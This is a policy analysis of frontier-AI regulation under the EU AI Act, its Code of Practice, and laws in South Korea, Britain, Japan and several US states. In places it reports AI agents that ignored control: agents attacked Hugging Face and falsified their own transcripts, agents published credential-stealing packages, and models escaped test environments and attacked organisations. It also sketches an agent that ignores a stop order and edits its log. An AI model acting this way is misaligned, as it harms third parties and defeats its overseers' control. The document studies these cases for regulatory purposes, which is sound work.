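The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

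Systemic risk, in the Act's definition, comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It can spread through the products built on them and damage public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 gives the developers of these models four more duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
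- to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's new enforcement body, without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

None of the other nineteen jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

The Act uses both of the ways of defining a frontier model described in the opening section, comparison with the best existing models and a fixed number. A model belongs in the stricter class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that they do if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can estimate the number of operations from its hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and are busy 40% of the time, together average 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a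 second and pass 10²⁵ after about 29 days.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses none. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class, based on criteria such as its test results, training data and number of users. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider such a decision.

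Opponents would find it harder to block an update to this threshold than to California's, because the Commission can make the change itself unless Parliament or the governments act to stop it. The threshold's effect could still drift in either direction. Cheaper chips, for example, could bring many ordinary models into the stricter class.

The AI Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about alignment with human intent in describing loss of control, and adds the risk of models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. A preamble only guides interpretation, and the binding text leaves open how much weight each risk deserves.

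### The AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office in early 2024 inside its directorate-general for digital policy. It planned a staff of more than 140, including technologists, lawyers and economists, in five units. One unit deals with AI safety, another with regulation, and the other three with research, innovation and socially useful applications.

The duties on models took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing a request for information is enough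 for a fine. The procedural rules, published on EUR-Lex, let the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before its enforcement powers began. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff but no law to enforce. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030.

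The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts that supports the enforcers and had recently held its first meeting. It also announces the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. The Commission has put out a tender for technical assistance, including help evaluating the safety of AI agents.

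Abate's job also covers "innovation and adoption", and the AI Office as a whole has the same two roles. Its parent directorate funds European AI and encourages firms to use it. Carrigan found that American agencies with this kind of double role performed worse. The conflict is milder here because the developers most exposed to enforcement by the AI Office are American, but it would become real if the office had to warn Mistral, which is French.

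The AI Office also lacks the independence that helped Italy's Garante. Its staff answer to the Commission, which negotiates trade with Washington. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile for this kind of reason.

### The Code of Practice

The binding articles are so short that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice determines most of what developers do. Independent experts wrote it with comments from more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who led the work on that chapter. Standards committees, which write the detailed rules for high-risk systems, had no comparable role,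 which probably explains much of the chapter's content.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter uses the usual definition of loss of control and lists misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and attempts to gain power among its possible causes. The first draft, in November 2024, also required signatories to assess large-scale discrimination. In the final version, developers should consider that risk but may judge it not to be systemic. The one visible shift during drafting was therefore away from rights and toward catastrophic risks, the opposite of what critics of host agencies would expect.

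For each new model, a developer that signs the chapter writes a framework that sorts each risk into tiers, usually by what the model can do, and states which tiers it will accept. The developer then tests the model. Outside evaluators normally test it too, unless the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also protect the model's weights, at least against insiders and non-state attackers. Finally, it sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning, normally by the day of release.

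The content of these steps is new, but their form comes from product law. Developers assess and document their own models, and no notified body has to approve them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers decide what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. The objection is a good one, because two developers could find the same tendency to deceive testers, put it in different tiers and both comply. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has proposed a more intrusive remedy, EU safety teams working inside the laboratories.

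The Code also carries over a concern with how companies organise themselves. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and gives a detailed checklist for them. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, where clear responsibility is valuable. But a company could complete the checklist without learning anything about its model. TÜV Rheinland's audits of the breast-implant maker had the same problem.

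In the literature that Schwab and colleagues review, writers disagree about whether the Code changes models or only the paperwork around them. One argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documentation only in Europe, at little extra cost. The reply is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market, so signatories will in effect follow the Code worldwide. The reply seems stronger for safeguards and security than for risk reports.

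OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it objected to the rules on transparency and copyright but not to those on catastrophic risk. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them. In 2026 the European Commission said that most of the relevant providers had signed.

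### What counts as a serious incident

The duty to report is the part of the new chapter that fits least well with the old law. Article 55 requires developers to report "serious incidents", but the Act defines the term only for AI systems. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, a commentary from the legal research institute LawAI, legislators did not adapt the definition when they added rules for models. The definition lists the same harms that providers of high-risk systems must report under Article 73.

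LawAI applies this list to OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. The incident involved about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack and some falsified their own transcripts. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, nobody was hurt, and "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition did not require OpenAI to report one of the most alarming failures of control on record, though OpenAI reported it to the AI Office anyway.

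The Commission had seen this gap, and its 2025 guidelines for model providers count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code has a similar rule and sets reporting deadlines, which start when the developer learns that its model was involved. These deadlines are almost the same as those for high-risk systems.

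| Event | Deadline under the Code | Deadline for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | None |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

The only new row is the one for cybersecurity. A model that deceives its testers or resists correction without breaking into anything does not trigger a report. The AI Office might still learn of this behavior from the developer's risk report, if the developer had looked for it.

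The guidelines are a small case of conversion within the new layer of rules, since the Commission gave an unchanged definition a wider meaning. LawAI finds the wider reading compelling, because reports exist to inform the regulator about systemic risk, but notes that neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and uncertainty about how widely the definition applies may be one reason.

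LawAI wants the Commission to state that attacks by a model count as incidents, to cover near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk, and to add the Code's other risks, such as loss of control. It also suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions, as in aviation.

The Act also borrows its trigger from product law, which applies when somebody puts a product on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI argues that the Act still covers the incident because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and went on public sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Once the Act applies, a useful report has to cover the internal model too. That argument works for this case, but the reporting duty might not apply to an incident involving only internal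 models. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission had told developers not to expect a sudden change. It said it preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks about a company's risk assessments, and to keep its formal powers for cases where talks were not enough. Two days before those powers took effect, the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their agents, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

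The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Some developers of advanced models did not receive these questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

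More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, probably more than received questions about safety. This difference is weak evidence of regulatory priorities, because the copyright duty applies to every provider, while the safety duties in Article 55 apply only to the few with the most capable models.

The later requests concentrated on loss of control. In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after what dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) described as several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. In November, Uuk reports, it followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also raised reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, the same problem that worried Britain's institute. The EU's older product law would not have led an inspector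 to ask about this.

The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints from firms that build on a model. Those firms are more likely to notice missing documentation than a deceptive model, so whistleblowers are probably more important for detecting loss-of-control risks.

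Campaigners want faster action. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarises. The groups call for the full range of measures, up to removal from the market, and for the capacity to check what developers declare about their computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office would depend on the companies it oversees for information about the danger, as the Minerals Management Service did.

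On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, which complicates any case because both companies' agents misbehaved during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had questioned whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. The Commission will probably argue that poor risk assessment during internal research is itself a breach. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires developers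 to address risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale.

If the Commission fines either company, the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. If the Court sides with the Commission, later Commissions would find it much harder to drop its broad reading of the Act. A ruling for the company could leave the testing of unreleased models largely outside the law.

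## Ministries, supervisors and online-safety regulators in twenty jurisdictions, 2024–2026

The European Union wrote duties for the developers of advanced models and created an office to enforce them. Few other governments could do the same. Most host no such developer and have relied heavily on existing ministries and regulators. The broadest evidence on this approach is the mapping that Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026 for the research groups Arcadia Impact and The Future Society.

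### What the mapping counted

The sample is the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and Peru. A jurisdiction qualified if, by the end of July 2026, no developer based there had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. France and Canada qualified because outside estimates put Mistral's and Cohere's models below that threshold.

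The researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models and checking claims about them, prohibitions and ways to detect breaches, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded an absence, to distinguish governments without a rule from those nobody had checked. The search produced 382 provisions and 205 absences. Only 85 of the provisions are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those.

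The documents name 144 bodies with some role in governing AI.

| Origin of the body | Number |
|---|---|
| Created for AI | 31 |
| Older, with a formal AI role added later | 84 |
| Older, with powers that reach AI but no formal AI role | 29 |

Close to four in five of these bodies existed before they took on an AI role. Ministries are the largest group, with 53, followed by 33 sectoral regulators. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of them are institutes like Britain's, which test models or advise but cannot enforce rules.

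Nearly half of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 that governments created for AI do. These are the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, and only the EU's can act on what it finds. So the officials most likely to recognise a dangerous model usually cannot order anyone to change it, and most officials who can order changes gained their expertise in other fields.

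### Inherited triggers

When a regulator adds AI to a reporting system it already runs, the system tends to keep its original trigger. For example, a duty to report fraud applies when fraud occurs, not when a model fails. Schwab and colleagues found eight reporting provisions that reuse channels from rules on financial crime, cyber incidents, data breaches or online content.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to process loan applications. An employee tells it to stop, but it carries on for an hour and edits its activity log to hide this. No customer loses money, no data leak, and the bank's services stay up. The table shows how four existing kinds of reporting rule apply to this case.

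| Reporting system | Trigger | Would the bank have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crime, Israel | Suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, including through generative AI or deepfakes | No |
| Personal data, EU | A breach of personal data | Probably not |
| Cybersecurity, India | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted attacks on software flaws | Perhaps, if the edited log counts as an incident |
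| Financial stability, South Korea | An AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system, or a concern that one may occur | No, because the guidance is voluntary, though it asks for a report if the bank sees a wider danger |

Officials can adapt an existing trigger without new legislation, as those in Israel and India did by adding AI to older lists. The additions cover people who use AI for crime or attacks, but the lists still omit systems that misbehave on their own. The Korean wording goes furthest, because concern about a future incident is enough to meet it, but it covers only financial companies.

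Borrowing from existing regulation also has advantages. Mature financial rules require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, and Schwab and colleagues found no AI rule in their sample that does this. Financial supervisors can also enforce rules that are not in statute. The five financial documents in the mapping contain 21 provisions, none of them statutory, but the researchers class fifteen as enforceable because a body with powers over the firms backs them. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect to be questioned about it, and in the Emirates it risks losing its licence. The Emirati central bank wants qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year, but this is ordinary supplier checking and binds the bank that buys a model, not the company that trained it.

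This arrangement works worst for catastrophic risk, because there are few older rules to build on. Of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping, 90 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 concern a harmful result. They cluster around manipulation, children and rights, where earlier laws already condemned the conduct. One prohibition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, and none covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

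New South Wales, in Australia, is an exception. Its Department of Customer Service wrote an AI assessment framework that state agencies must use. The framework includes questions on whether a system can be shut down without resisting, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. Elsewhere in the sample, only India's guidelines call for tests of this kind. A department that exists to improve public services therefore puts more questions about loss of control to state agencies than most AI institutes have the power to put to developers, though its questions cover only AI that the state uses.

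### What the figures leave open

Schwab and colleagues mapped texts and did not observe whether firms file reports or whether regulators act on them. They recorded each body's formal powers but not its staff or budget. Because they chose the jurisdictions deliberately, the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. They left out defence and national security, which may well contain some rules on weapons and control. Their framework comes partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU scores best.

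The reliance on older institutions fits the concentration on uses of AI and the gap between testing and enforcement, but the paper offers a causal link only as a hypothesis for comparative studies or fieldwork. That caution is right, because there is a simpler explanation. A government with no frontier developer on its territory may regulate uses because they are all it can reach, whichever office does the work. The four-in-five figure also lacks a comparison. Most bodies that regulate drones are probably older than drones, so the figure alone doesn't show that governments have treated AI unusually.

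### South Korea: the promoter as regulator

South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample, apart from the EU, that has chosen to put binding duties on the developers of advanced models. Its Framework Act on AI passed in December 2024 with 260 votes from the 264 members present and took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, is also in charge of promoting the industry, and the Act itself covers both regulation and promotion. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* lists the Act's support measures, including research funding, data infrastructure, training, and help for start-ups and for companies expanding abroad.

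The strictest duties apply to "high-performance AI". A system belongs in that class only if it meets three conditions at once:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026);
- it uses cutting-edge technology;
- its level of risk could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* puts the third test.

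In Korea, an operator must manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life once the system meets certain conditions. The first is a training-compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's, so a training run that crossed the EU threshold after 29 days would need about 290 days to cross Korea's at the same pace. The second is that the system must be cutting-edge, so the duties could stop applying to a model when better ones appear, although it is no less dangerous than before.

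The Act refers to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but does not name weapons of mass destruction or loss of control among its risks. It created no channel for reporting serious incidents, so the only Korean reporting rule in the mapping came from the financial supervisor. A draft notice under consultation in July 2026 may fill part of that gap. The mapping's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers.

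The difference has had little effect so far, because the ministry is hardly enforcing the Act. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry emphasises "minimum regulation" and will generally put off investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. It runs a help desk for companies through the Korea Software Industry Association. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", and notes that the government renamed the Act's central oversight body, the National AI Committee, as the National AI Strategy Committee. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, criticises the Act from the opposite side, praising the industrial policy but calling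 the computing threshold a blunt instrument.

Since the Act took effect, its promotional half has grown faster than its safety half. Amendments in force since 21 July support groups who struggle to use AI and require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying (Edaily, *Six Months of the AI Basic Act*, 2026). Another amendment requires organisations to share training data built with government money (Lee Kyung-tae, *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes*, 2026). The stricter safety proposals are still bills. Ahn Se-jun, in *Around Ten Bills to Amend the AI Basic Act* (2026), counted nine new bills in about six weeks of the summer. One would let the state designate and manage models that gravely threaten national security or public safety, and another would make companies set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance.

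The ministry is also preparing its own reform. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *AI Basic Act Study Group Begins Drafting*, reports that a group of 50 people from universities, industry and civil society moved on to drafting in September, with AI agents on the agenda. But on 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee set principles that are likely to limit this reform. Under these principles, described by Kim Dong-won (2026) in *AI Legislation Will Start with Existing Laws*, ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. The principles still allow quick legislation against misuse that has become a real danger to life or basic rights and that existing law cannot handle. They also allow separate laws in fields such as AI data centres, where speed matters for industrial competitiveness. The wish for order is understandable, since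 members of parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months. The committee also created a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

In the theory's terms, Korea has adopted layering as official policy. Its Act has not undergone a purpose shift, because legislators combined promotion and safety from the start. Nobody has enforced the safety duty, so it provides no evidence either way. The ministry faces the same conflict between promotion and safety that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission, but it is weaker for advanced models than it looks. Under the mapping's selection rule, no Korean developer had trained a model large enough to meet the first condition, so for now the high-performance duties can apply only to foreign companies. The conflict will become serious if the ministry succeeds in promoting Korean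 AI, which its minister said in November he wants to be world-class soon.

### Britain: a content regulator and the chatbots it cannot reach

The British documents in the mapping contain 44 provisions, of which twelve are binding. All twelve are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act and also regulates broadcasting, phone networks and the post.

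Parliament designed the Online Safety Act to make websites deal with illegal content and protect children. It covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and sites that publish pornography. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search several websites and cannot produce pornography.

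After people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexual images of real people, including children, Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties at issue, which concern illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom opened another case that month against Novi, the company behind the AI service Joi.com, as Katten's *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms* records. In early February, Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI, which offers Grok as a separate app, over the images, but it continued to examine xAI's age checks. Grok could make the same image on X and in the separate app, and the main legal difference was whether other users could come across it.

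Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, argues that this is more than a loophole. The Act is about limiting the spread of content, so a company assessing its risks must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may travel. That makes little sense for content a chatbot shows to one person. Conversations can also harm people without containing anything illegal. Extending the Act to every chatbot would therefore cover the companies without giving them suitable duties. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons also thought chatbots would need their own rules, and feared these would complicate a law that is already too prescriptive.

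Ofcom had first read the Act more broadly. In November 2024, after reports of suicides linked to chatbots, it told companies that the Act covers bots which users build and share, and that whatever such bots write counts as user content. Rei-Anderson doubts the second claim, because the Act mostly protects against content that another user may encounter. By December 2025 Ofcom was telling the public that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. This fits the theory's point about discretion, since detailed definitions leave officials little room for conversion.

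Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to force all chatbot providers to obey the illegal-content duties, DW reported in February. Under the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint if the person shown did not consent, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, ministers are expected to use new powers to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots through secondary legislation, which needs no new Act. The rules were precise and the government, with its large majority, faced few vetoes, conditions in which Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts displacement. Ministers chose layering instead, probably because nobody wanted to get rid of the old rules, and the table's predictions are less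 reliable when reformers like the law they are changing.

Ofcom's enforcement against AI services has been active but slow. It planned for staff to test X and Grok in February and March with accounts and devices that it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*). In October, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. The investigation was still open after nine months. Italy's Garante took ChatGPT offline in ten days because it could issue an urgent order itself, a power Ofcom lacks. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's online safety director explained that Ofcom can ask a court to block a service only while a breach is continuing, and suggested a new power to order interim action in urgent cases.

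The rest of Ofcom's AI work also focuses on content and child protection, as Parliament asked, so its purpose has not shifted. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November it published research on companionship with chatbots, including *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) and a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The drawback is that AISI studies whether models can deceive or escape but has no power over them, while Ofcom, which can issue fines, deals with images and conversations.

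### Japan: guidance that companies obey

The mapping records 25 Japanese provisions in five documents, none of which is law. On paper, Japan's system is among the weakest in the sample. But an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of telecommunications guidance on screening suppliers for security reasons, which didn't name a supplier, though everyone understood which one it meant.

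Japan's most demanding document on AI is a 2026 guideline for government departments that buy generative AI. Suppliers must complete check sheets and meet testing requirements, and officials verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model. Public bodies must also report AI incidents to another part of government. These rules take effect through bidding for contracts, which gives the government some influence over foreign developers that it cannot license or tax.

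The evidence on compliance is thin, since it rests largely on one anonymous interview, but the mapping offers two parallels. In Chile, commercial chatbots began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, despite early resistance from industry. In the Emirates, the central bank's guidance works in practice like law. Companies in Japan and the Emirates comply because they need contracts or licences from the body that wrote the guidance. A developer that sells nothing to the Japanese government has less reason to comply. The Japanese guideline also applies only to purchases, so it would not cover a model that misbehaves in a laboratory abroad before anyone buys it.

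Whether a rule is legally binding is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Korea's ministry has chosen not to enforce its statute for now, while suppliers in Japan appear to follow guidance that has no legal force. However, guidance is easier to withdraw than a statute, and nobody outside the ministry could go to court to keep it.

### Should these states govern models at all?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, does not think the shortage of rules for developers is a failure. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he calls it "untenable" to believe that middle powers can exert much influence on how American and Chinese companies build frontier systems. He argues that the US government treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, so no treaty will bind it, and that earlier European technology laws spread abroad partly because few politicians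 were paying attention, which has changed. He wants safety campaigners to work on deployment instead, by making societies more resilient to misuse and protecting people from losing economic power. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

On this view, AI rules belong with regulators such as bank supervisors and online-safety regulators, because they already know the people who use the technology. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these governments have already made the change Leicht recommends, since the great majority of their rules concern procurement, platforms, public administration and finance. They also think a government could do more without a treaty, for example by attaching a consequence to the tests its own institute runs.

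The disagreement is about where each harm can be stopped. A court can punish fraud and a supervisor can correct a biased lending tool, whoever trained the model. But Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model will produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. By the time a national regulator sees such an image, the harm has already happened. Loss of control is even harder for a national regulator to stop, because the worst cases on record began inside developers' or testers' own systems, before any customer was involved. Leicht could answer that a rule made in Seoul or London would not have prevented those cases either. The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence against him, though they come from a market far larger than any other in the sample and have not yet led to a penalty.

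Leicht himself does not think governing deployment is enough to keep these countries secure. In an interview Reed published, he urges allied democracies to build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. They would then have developers within their own jurisdiction, and the governments regulating those developers would also have funded them.

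## US states place frontier AI laws in emergency, financial and legal offices, 2025–2026

Unlike most governments in the previous section, California has frontier developers to regulate, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2025 it passed the first American law aimed at catastrophic risk from their models, and New York and Illinois followed. The three laws have nearly the same definitions, but California and Illinois gave theirs to emergency managers, while New York chose its supervisor of banks and insurers. In all three states the attorney general, the state's elected chief lawyer, also has a role. Because the laws impose such similar duties, differences in how they work should come mostly from the choice of agency.

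### Three laws with one definition

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Government Technology, it would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the bill's definitions and regulations. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and the government checks what they disclose. The next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, created no board, and took effect on 1 January 2026.

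New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

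- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only two of the seven purposes in the opening section, catastrophic misuse and loss of control. It leaves out bias, deepfakes, harm to children and ordinary product faults, unless one of these kills dozens of people in one of the listed ways.

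The laws put most of their duties on large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents.

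The deadlines in the table come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
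| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Ownership statement every two years, and a fee | Ownership statement every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

### How each state came to its host

According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the reporting system was meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already does much the same for wildfires and earthquakes. Once legislators had defined the danger as a disaster, an emergency office was an obvious place to send the reports, and they did not have to create a new body.

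According to PYMNTS, the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to send their safety protocols to the state's homeland security and emergency division and to the attorney general. It would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In early 2026 she signed an amending law that replaced the whole article with a version close to California's. The new version dropped the ban on risky releases and placed the law under the state's financial regulator.

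In Mahoney and Thelen's theory this was displacement, which they expect where the old rules have weak defenders. The old rules had never taken effect, so nobody yet depended on them, and the governor could threaten a veto. The purpose stayed the same, since the new text is still about catastrophe, but the duty became weaker because the state gave up a power to forbid something and kept only a right to be told about it.

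Kaitlin Asrow, acting head of New York's Department of Financial Services, argued that the department suited the role because it had experience balancing innovation with safeguards, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. The argument has some force because the department has regulated a new technology before, licensing cryptocurrency businesses since 2015. It also suggests that the department sees its task as balancing the two, while the legislature's findings are mostly about preventing harm.

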